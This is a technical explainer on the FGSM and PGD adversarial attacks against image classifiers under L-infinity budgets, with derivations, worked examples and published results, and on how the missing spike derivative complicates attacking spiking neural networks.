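# FGSM and PGD attacks under L-infinity budgets, and how they are adapted to spiking neural networks

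## The attack problem and the spiking neuron

Adversarial attacks on image classifiers make small changes to an image so that a neural network puts it in the wrong class. Two standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), choose the direction of each change from the gradient of the network's loss, which measures how fast the network's error changes as each pixel value increases. Spiking neural networks are brain-inspired networks whose neurons communicate by 0-or-1 spikes over several time steps. Engineers want them mainly because they can run on specialised low-power chips. Spiking networks do not supply a usable gradient, so an attacker must choose a substitute for it before running FGSM or PGD.

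### The constrained problem

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) broadly defines an adversarial example as any input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. This definition is hard to work with because an attacker with no limits could paste a photograph of a dog over a photograph of a cat, and the answer "dog" would then be correct. The working definition therefore starts from a real image with a known label and limits how much the attacker may change it.

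Write the image x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. Let f be the classifier, y the correct label, δ the change that the attacker adds, and L the loss. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The attack is then:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ,
subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every input value i.

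The attacker wants to change the predicted class, but uses the loss as a smoother substitute objective. With ten classes, a loss above about 2.3 means that the correct class has a probability below one tenth, so another class must have a higher one. Below that value, the predicted class may or may not have changed. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the smallest δ that changes the class, which shows how accuracy falls as ε grows rather than giving its value at a single ε. FGSM and PGD solve the version with a fixed ε.

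The L-infinity norm of δ is the largest absolute value among its entries, so the first constraint limits this norm to ε, the L-infinity budget. The set of allowed images is called a ball, though it is a box around x with sides of length 2ε. The limit applies to each pixel value separately, so an attacker who changes one value by the full ε can still change every other value by ε.

Most papers on small colour images set ε to 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range. A value of 128 can end anywhere from 120 to 136, but a value of 250 can rise only to 255, because the second constraint keeps the result a valid image. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The attacker may change all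 3,072 values at once.

### Why the limit is only roughly "looks the same"

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) originally justified this kind of limit by image precision in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that because 8-bit images discard everything finer than 1/255 of the range, a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. A budget of 8/255 is eight times too large for this argument and relies on the looser assumption that changes of this size don't change the true label.

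The assumption fails in both directions. Some changes that people barely notice, such as shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel, fall far outside the box (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018). And some changes inside the box alter what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such changes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and asked people to label the results. People chose a different digit for 21% of the images altered by an automated method at ε = 0.3, and for 88% of those altered by hand at ε = 0.4. One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4. It agreed with the human labels on 12% of the hand-altered images, because it kept giving the original answer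 after the digit had changed.

Those MNIST budgets are at least about ten times 8/255, so the result is weak evidence about CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the smaller budget. They trained a network that still classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, and the team judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label.

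The study was small, with only three raters, all from the same laboratory. The network's robustness also matters, because earlier work had found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. Still, 727 images are about 7% of the test set. An error of that size is serious when researchers are debating the last few percentage points of a very robust model's accuracy, but minor when a network's accuracy drops to zero.

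The L-infinity test is limited but useful. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, treats resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that fails within the L-infinity budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

### Kinds of attack and measures of success

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute gradients through it. Carlini and colleagues make this the default for testing defences, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A transfer attack doesn't require that knowledge. The attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. This often works because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, models with different structures and training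 data tend to misclassify the same examples. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack aims for one class t that the attacker chooses, so the attacker lowers L(f(x + δ), t) instead of raising the loss on y. The formula above is the untargeted version, which most work on spiking networks uses.

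Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation the budget allows. Researchers cannot search every allowed perturbation, so they report accuracy under the attacks they ran, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. For example, *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a spiking network with 93.32% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy falls to 14.05% under FGSM, which takes one step, and to 0.00% under PGD with seven steps.

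Attack success rate measures the same event from the attacker's side, but Carlini and colleagues point out that papers differ on whether to count only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks that work without access to the model's weights, counts only those inputs. Readers can sometimes infer part of a paper's definition from its reported numbers. One spiking network in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) has a clean accuracy of 90.65%, so it misclassifies 9.35% of images without any attack. The reported success rate of a one-step attack at 2/255 is 4.10%, which cannot include those images. If the rate is a share of the correctly classified images, robust accuracy is 0.9065 × (1 − 0.0410), or 86.9%.

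The constrained problem also gives the standard defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against its current weights, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, carried out on whatever the attack produced. The price is computing time. By Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate, the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training nine times as expensive.

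### The spiking neuron

An ordinary artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number. A leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron also adds up weighted inputs, but it keeps a running total that drains away over time, and it passes on only a 0 or a 1. The idea is old. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, trace it to Louis Lapicque, who in 1907 ran currents through the nerve of a frog's leg and concluded that a neuron behaves roughly like a circuit of a resistor and a capacitor. In the discrete form that most attack papers use, the neuron follows two rules at each time step t:

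u[t] = τ·u[t−1]·(1 − s[t−1]) + I[t]

s[t] = 1 if u[t] ≥ V_th, and 0 otherwise

Here u is the membrane potential (the running total), I[t] is the weighted input at step t plus a constant, and V_th is the threshold. The leak factor τ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old potential is kept. The term (1 − s[t−1]) resets the neuron by multiplying the old potential by zero if the neuron spiked at the previous step.

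This is a hard reset. Some networks use a soft reset, which subtracts the threshold from the potential and keeps any excess. Eshraghian and colleagues have found that a version of the soft reset can improve accuracy, and say that nobody knows why. The symbol τ is also easy to misread. *Rate Coding or Direct Coding* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a time constant, so its value of 2 means half the potential survives each step.

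For example, a neuron with τ = 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.60 reaches potentials of 0.60, 0.90 and 1.05, so it spikes at the third step. It then resets, and its potential at the fourth step is 0.60. It has spiked once in four steps, a firing rate of 0.25. If the input rises to 0.66, the potentials become 0.66, 0.99 and 1.155, but the spikes stay the same. If the input rises to 0.67, the second potential becomes 1.005, and the neuron spikes at steps two and four, twice as often.

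### Images in, classes out

A spiking network runs for a fixed number of time steps, and every layer updates at each one. Wang and colleagues use four steps for still images, and Kim and colleagues use ten in their attack experiments. A still image has no time dimension, so something has to supply one. Two methods dominate:

- Direct coding feeds the same image at every step: x[t] = x. The first layer receives ordinary decimal numbers, and its neurons turn them into spikes.
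- Poisson coding, also known as rate coding, feeds random spikes. At each step, each pixel value is compared with a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and the input is 1 if the pixel value is larger. The probability of a spike therefore equals the pixel's brightness.

Under Poisson coding, a pixel of brightness 0.8 produces an average of eight spikes in ten time steps, in a pattern that varies between runs. A change of 8/255 in brightness moves that average by about 0.3 of a spike. This randomness lowers accuracy when there are few time steps. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, the same type of network with four time steps reaches 94.72% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with direct coding and 76.98% with Poisson coding.

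The simplest readout picks the class whose output neuron spiked most often. With four time steps, each count can take only five values, so ties occur easily. Kim and colleagues instead let the output neurons accumulate potential without spiking, and turn the totals into class probabilities. This gives a smooth loss at the last layer, and the attacker needs to know how that loss depends on the pixels.

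### The missing derivative

To find how the loss changes with each pixel, the attacker applies the chain rule backwards from the loss to the image, multiplying the derivatives of every operation along the way. Each spiking layer contributes the factor ∂s/∂u, the rate at which a neuron's output s changes with its potential u. But s is a step function of u, equal to 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where, as *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) explains, it is ill defined. One zero factor makes the whole product zero. Poisson coding adds another step function before the first layer, because comparing a pixel with a random number also gives only 0 or 1.

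So the exact gradient is zero for almost every image, and an attack that follows its sign does not move. The network may still be just as easy to fool. In the example above, going from 0.66 to 0.67 doubled the spike count, even though the derivative at 0.66 was zero. People who train spiking networks have the same problem, and most of them replace the derivative with a smooth approximation called a surrogate gradient. An attacker can do that too, but the strength of the attack then depends on which surrogate the attacker picks.

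## FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

Suppose for now that the attacker has a usable gradient, as with an ordinary network. In FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient once, then raises every input value with a positive gradient by ε and lowers every value with a negative gradient by ε. FGSM is still a standard attack. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014, partly as a fast attack and partly as evidence for a theory, now disputed, of why adversarial examples exist.

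### Deriving the step

Write L(x) for the loss on image x with its correct label, and g for the gradient of that loss at x, with one entry g_i for each input value. For small changes, the loss is close to a linear function:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n.

The attacker wants to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping every |δ_i| at or below ε. Because the L-infinity budget limits each input value separately, the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately too. If g_i is positive, the best choice is δ_i = +ε. If g_i is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|g_i|, so the answer is:

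δ = ε·sign(g), which raises the linearised loss by ε(|g_1| + … + |g_n|) = ε‖g‖₁.

The sign function gives +1, −1 or 0 for each entry, and ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values.

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because an L-infinity budget limits each pixel's change separately. An L2 budget instead limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the rest. The linearised loss then rises most when each pixel changes in proportion to its gradient, which gives δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂ and an increase of ε‖g‖₂. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the general rule that an attack with an L_p budget can raise the linearised loss by up to ε times the L_q norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

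A step along the raw gradient leaves part of an L-infinity budget unused. With two inputs and a gradient of (3, 1), the sign step is (ε, ε), which raises the loss by 4ε to a first-order approximation. The raw gradient, scaled to fit the budget, gives a step of (ε, ε/3), which raises it by only 3.33ε. The gap is much larger in an image with a few large gradients and thousands of small ones. Some attackers still use the raw gradient, a variant that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists as the fast gradient value method.

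The sign step also discards the size of the gradient. Multiplying every g_i by a thousandth doesn't change the step unless the computer rounds the result to zero. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found this rounding in networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that made the scores going into the last layer about a hundred times larger. FGSM failed at first because the networks became so confident that most gradients rounded to zero. Unless the gradients round to zero, errors in their scale don't affect FGSM, so a spiking network's surrogate gradient only has to get the signs right.

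### Clipping and targets

The formula can push a pixel outside the valid range, so the attacker cuts each value off at 0 and 1:

x′ = min(1, max(0, x + ε·sign(g))).

Under the linear approximation, clipping still gives the best allowed image, because the range limit also applies to each value separately. At ε = 8/255, an 8-bit image needs no rounding, since changing its pixel values by eight levels leaves them whole numbers.

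For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target class t and steps against it:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(f(x), t)), followed by the same clipping.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggests targeting either a random class or the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Wiyatno and colleagues explain that targeting the least likely class avoids trivial errors, such as confusing the Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes in ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, which an untargeted attack might produce.

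### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples come from the linear behavior of deep networks, whereas the usual guess before 2014 was extreme non-linearity. In a model that computes a weighted sum w·x, adding δ to the input changes the output by w·δ. If each input can change by at most ε, the output rises most when δ = ε·sign(w) and falls most when δ = −ε·sign(w). With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output shifts by εmn. The limit on each input doesn't depend on n, but the shift grows with n, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

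For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. With weights all of magnitude 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now suppose that someone adds random noise instead, moving each value up or down by the full ε on the toss of a coin. The pixels change by exactly as much as before, but the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of εm√n:

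√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The attack changes the output √n, or about 55, times as much as typical noise of the same size. If the output is the log-odds of the correct class in a two-class model, the attack can lower that class's probability from 70% to 47%, which changes the prediction. The noise typically moves the probability by less than half a percentage point.

This explains why a network can tolerate noise and still be easy to attack. It also implies that training on noisy images won't help much, which Goodfellow and colleagues tested on MNIST. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. The error rate was 86.2% after training with random ±ε noise, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Training on FGSM images lowered it to 17.9%, though this resistance often fails against attacks with more steps.

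Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to treat as linear. Engineers prefer nearly linear components because they are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged.

### The 2014 experiments

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which separates two classes with a weighted sum of the inputs. The loss is curved, but it always rises as that sum moves towards the wrong class, so the attacker only has to push the sum as far as possible. The sign step does that for any ε, with or without clipping. In a test of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised a logistic regression model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

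Goodfellow and colleagues then tried the same step on other models:

| Model | Data | ε | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (one layer, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

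Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so the network is built from linear pieces. The results for these networks fit the theory well. The softmax classifier did worse than chance, since random guessing among ten classes would give an error of 90%.

These budgets were large, however. An ε of 0.25 is about 64 levels out of 255, eight times the 8/255 that is now common for colour images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. The CIFAR-10 budget is harder to compare because the team rescaled the images first, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range.

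The RBF (radial basis function) network, included as a contrast, has units that respond only to inputs near a stored point, so its output doesn't keep growing in one direction as a weighted sum does. It still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, but with almost no confidence, whereas its confidence on clean digits was 60.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues read this as support for the linear explanation. They couldn't turn it into a defence, because every model they built with enough of this non-linearity to resist attack had a high error on its own training data.

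"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also uses its linearity theory to explain why attacks transfer. If different networks all learn something like the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. The paper tested adversarial digits made against a maxout network on a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the second model also misclassified a digit, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. This is decent evidence that the models share a linear component, although even the RBF network agreed far more often than chance.

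### What later work made of the explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016) made what is probably the best objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, which is that the shift of 0.96 should be judged relative to the original output. If all the weights in the example above are positive and the average pixel value is 0.5, the output is about 15.4, and the attack changes it by only 6%. A larger image increases the output and the shift in the same proportion, so having more inputs does not by itself make the model easier to fool.

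They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. They also built an artificial problem with 10,000 inputs, in which one class of images has a black right half and the other a white one. A linear classifier learned it perfectly, and the only way to fool it was to turn the right half grey, a clearly visible change. So a linear classifier with many inputs does not necessarily have adversarial examples.

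Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recovered part of the original argument by accounting for the actual size of the weights. Engineers usually start training from random weights whose size scales as 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, which keeps a unit's output about the same size however many inputs it has. The effect of the attack then grows as √n instead of n, but it still grows relative to the output. In the running example, giving the 3,072 weights random signs makes the typical output about 0.3 (if pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1), so a shift of 0.96 is about three times the output.

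Training could have undone this, so they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side and trained a network at each size. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew as √n, and networks trained on larger images were easier to attack, although their clean accuracy stayed the same. The effect weakened and then disappeared as they trained the networks more strongly against attacks. This may explain why the two experiments disagreed, since Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers were also trained with a penalty that kept their weights small.

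Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, that one step along the gradient flips the output of most two-layer networks with random weights. The step needed is about 1/√n of the input's length, and the gradient hardly changes over that distance. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, extended the result to deeper networks and removed the limit on their width. Both proofs apply to networks with random weights, before any training, and use L2 steps rather than sign steps.

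But the evidence points against the idea that less linear networks are more robust, as they should be if too much linearity were the problem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes that less linear classifiers are no more robust, and that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation breaks down. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured how far ImageNet networks depart from linearity around 10,000 test images, and found the departure about a hundred times smaller in networks trained to resist attack than in ordinary ones.

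The formula for the gain, ε‖g‖₁, may explain this, because it implies that a linear function is easier to attack when its slope is steeper. Linearity explains why a single step can find adversarial examples, but whether any exist depends more on steepness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was. They used a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255, which is an easier test of the linear approximation than usual.

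Why ordinary training produces such steep functions is an open question. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* points to patterns in the data that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point to superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than it has neurons, and say that the field has no consensus. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They estimate that the images an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, so every image lies close to every class. Montanari and Wu objected that earlier geometric accounts explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why one gradient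 step finds them, and this objection seems to apply here too.

### Where one step fails

FGSM relies on the gradient at x remaining a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget. If the loss curves before then, the sign step can end at the wrong corner of the box. Take a model with two inputs and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a budget of ε = 1. Suppose that the loss changes by:

δ_1 + δ_2 − 3δ_1δ_2.

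At the starting point the gradient is (1, 1), so FGSM moves to the corner (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 2. The true change is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the attack has made the model more confident in the correct answer. The corner (1, −1) would have raised the loss by 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. Increasing either input alone raises the loss, but increasing both by the full step lowers it, and the gradient at the starting point does not capture this interaction.

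Whether this matters depends on the size of the budget. In the same example with a general ε, the FGSM corner gains 2ε − 3ε² and the corner (ε, −ε) gains 3ε². FGSM picks the best corner when ε is below 1/3, but when ε is above 2/3 it does worse than leaving the input unchanged.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) defines γ as the largest gap within the budget between the true loss and its linear approximation. The loss at the FGSM corner is at least L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ, and no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss above L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ. FGSM's loss is therefore at most 2γ below the maximum. In the two-input example, γ is 3, so the bound is 6, and the actual shortfall is 4.

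On real networks, the single step fails most clearly in targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner picked a random wrong class for each image and searched for any ε at which a single sign step would produce it. They found one for 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. For the other images, the step went in the wrong direction for the chosen class. A larger budget would not have helped, because the search already covered different values of ε. When they took many small sign steps instead, recomputing the gradient after each one, they reached the chosen class for at least 99% of images on all three datasets.

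## PGD: repeated steps, projection and clipping

PGD replaces the one large step of FGSM with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each, so the attacker can change direction where the loss surface curves. Small steps can add up to more than ε, so after each step the attacker moves any input value that is more than ε from its original back to the edge of that range. PGD is still the usual test of a network's robustness, but the result depends on the step size, the number of steps and the loss function. Poor choices of these have made many weak defences look strong.

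### The algorithm

The attacker picks a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps K, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start at x⁽⁰⁾, which is either the original image x or a random point inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image: g = ∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y).
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign: z = x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α·sign(g).
4. Project z into the budget by cutting each value z_i off at x_i − ε and x_i + ε.
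5. Clip each value to the range from 0 to 1. The result is x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until K steps are done.

The limits in line 4 always refer to the original image, not to the image from the previous step. The algorithm is the same as FGSM when K = 1, α = ε and it starts at x. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so PGD with 20 steps needs about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

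The name includes "descent" because Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss. Like FGSM, PGD follows the sign of the gradient rather than the raw gradient. This makes α easier to choose, since every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α.

### Why projection is only a clip

Projecting z means finding the allowed point p that is nearest to it, which is the point that minimises

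(p_1 − z_1)² + (p_2 − z_2)² + … + (p_n − z_n)², with each p_i between x_i − ε and x_i + ε.

As in the derivation of FGSM, the attacker can solve for each value separately. If z_i is within its limits, the best choice is p_i = z_i. If z_i is too high, the nearest allowed value is x_i + ε, and if it is too low, x_i − ε. The projection therefore clips each value to its limits. Under an L2 budget, the attacker would instead shrink the whole change δ by the factor ε/‖δ‖₂.

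Lines 4 and 5 also merge into a single clip:

x_i⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = min(u_i, max(l_i, z_i)), where l_i = max(0, x_i − ε) and u_i = min(1, x_i + ε).

To see why, suppose z_i is above u_i. If x_i + ε is at most 1, the first clip brings z_i down to x_i + ε and the second changes nothing. If x_i + ε is more than 1, the first clip leaves a value above 1 and the second cuts it to 1. Either way the result is u_i. The same reasoning applies when z_i is below l_i, and neither clip changes a value inside both ranges. The argument requires the two ranges to overlap, and they always do because both contain x_i. A program can therefore compute l and u once, before the first step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, already wrote both limits as one clip.

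### Three pixels

Take three values, 0.50, 0.98 and 0.01, with ε = 8/255 (about 0.0314) and α = 2/255 (about 0.0078). The merged limits are 0.4686 to 0.5314 for the first value, 0.9486 to 1 for the second, and 0 to 0.0414 for the third. Suppose the attack starts at the original image, and the gradient at every step is positive for the first two values and negative for the third.

| Step | First value | Second value | Third value |
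|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.9800 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.5078 | 0.9878 | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 0.5157 | 0.9957 | 0 (clipped from −0.0057) |
| 3 | 0.5235 | 1 (clipped from 1.0035) | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5314 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5314 (clipped from 0.5392) | 1 | 0 |

The first value stops at the edge of the budget. The other two stop at the edge of the pixel range, after changes of only 0.02 and 0.01. If all three gradients changed sign at the sixth step, however, the values would move back from these limits to 0.5235, 0.9922 and 0.0078.

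They can do so because the attacker stores the clipped values. Carlini and Wagner describe an alternative, clipped gradient descent, in which the attacker lets the stored value exceed the limit and clips only the copy passed to the network. Suppose the second stored value has reached 1.02. The network receives 1, and a slightly lower stored value would still be clipped to 1, so the derivative is zero. The stored value then stays at 1.02 even if a darker pixel would help the attack.

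Steps of two levels, like the FGSM step of eight, keep an 8-bit image on whole levels. A random start or a step of ε/10 (0.8 of a level here) produces fractional levels, so the attacker has to round at the end. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding slightly weakens attacks that make very small changes. They corrected this by searching nearby whole-level images, changing one value at a time, which worked in every case.

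### From the basic iterative method to PGD

Kurakin and colleagues' version, the basic iterative method, starts at the original image and moves each pixel value by one level per step. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in levels, so a budget of 8 gives ten steps. They chose this rule by trial, to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable.

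"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared the basic iterative method with FGSM on Inception v3, an image classifier, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM roughly halved accuracy even at the smallest budget, ε = 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, but larger budgets added little until ε passed 32. The basic iterative method was stronger for budgets below 48. The paper's explanation is that FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, whereas small steps can find finer patterns.

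Mądry and colleagues used the same update a year later, with a random start and a larger step. They trained with seven steps of two levels each and used 20 steps for their hardest test. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find a much higher loss than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

Researchers now use the name PGD for both versions. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, starts its PGD attack from the clean image, which makes it the basic iterative method. Two papers that report "PGD-10" may therefore have run different attacks.

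### What the extra steps revealed in 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version at ε = 8/255. The figures are the percentages of test images that the network still classified correctly:

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
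| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

Against FGSM, the network trained on FGSM images is by far the most robust of the three, and it even classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones. But seven small PGD steps reduce its accuracy to zero. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a narrow set of images that the network can learn to recognise them without becoming robust to other attacks.

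The network trained on PGD images was far more robust, although its accuracy also kept falling as the attack got stronger, by about ten points between FGSM and 20-step PGD. These results were remarkable in 2017 but now rank near the bottom.

### Step size and number of steps

A value must travel 2ε to cross from one edge of the budget to the other, and the farthest it can travel is the step size times the number of steps. Even recent papers differ widely in how far they let it travel. The table includes three more: *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), which tracks PGD step by step; *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a defence; and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025), which speeds the attack up.

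| Source | Step size | Steps | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, at a budget of 8 levels | ε/8 | 10 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, training | ε/4 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, hardest test | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* | ε/10 | 10 | ε |
| *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* | ε/10 | 20 and 100 | 2ε and 10ε |
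| Durgule | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| Doldo and colleagues | ε/4 | up to 1,000 | 250ε |

Choosing a step size so that ten steps add up to exactly ε is a poor choice, because the attack often leaves part of its budget unused and the network then looks more robust than it is. Starting from the clean image, a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps. A single step in the opposite direction leaves it 0.8ε from its original value.

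Extra steps eventually add little. Doldo and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, and the typical image needed only three steps. For twelve networks built to resist attack, the median was two or three steps among the images that PGD could fool at all. A few images take hundreds of steps or more, so evaluation guidelines recommend setting the step limit to at least 1,000.

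The number of steps is not a good measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few steps, often well below what a better attack can reach. They ran PGD on 43 networks with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. Steps of ε/4 with momentum gave the lowest accuracy most often, with an average of 54.84% under the cross-entropy loss. Replacing the fixed step with a more elaborate rule lowered this average to 54.00%. Keeping the fixed step but changing the loss lowered it to 50.42%, a drop about five times as large.

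### The loss

Cross-entropy works badly against very confident networks. Suppose there are only two classes, and write z_y and z_o for the network's raw scores (its logits) for the correct class and the other one. The gradient is then

∇ₓL = (1 − p_y)(∇ₓz_o − ∇ₓz_y),

where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the correct score is ahead by 10, the first factor is about 0.00005, which doesn't affect a sign step. If it is ahead by 110, the factor is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and PGD stalls just as FGSM did against defensive distillation.

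Multiplying all the scores by a constant can make the loss gradient vanish numerically without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, a 2019 defence. Nearly every entry of the network's gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. PGD worked much better when they divided the scores by a constant before computing the loss.

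The loss that gave 50.42% comes from Carlini and Wagner, and is simply the highest wrong score minus the correct score:

CW = max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y.

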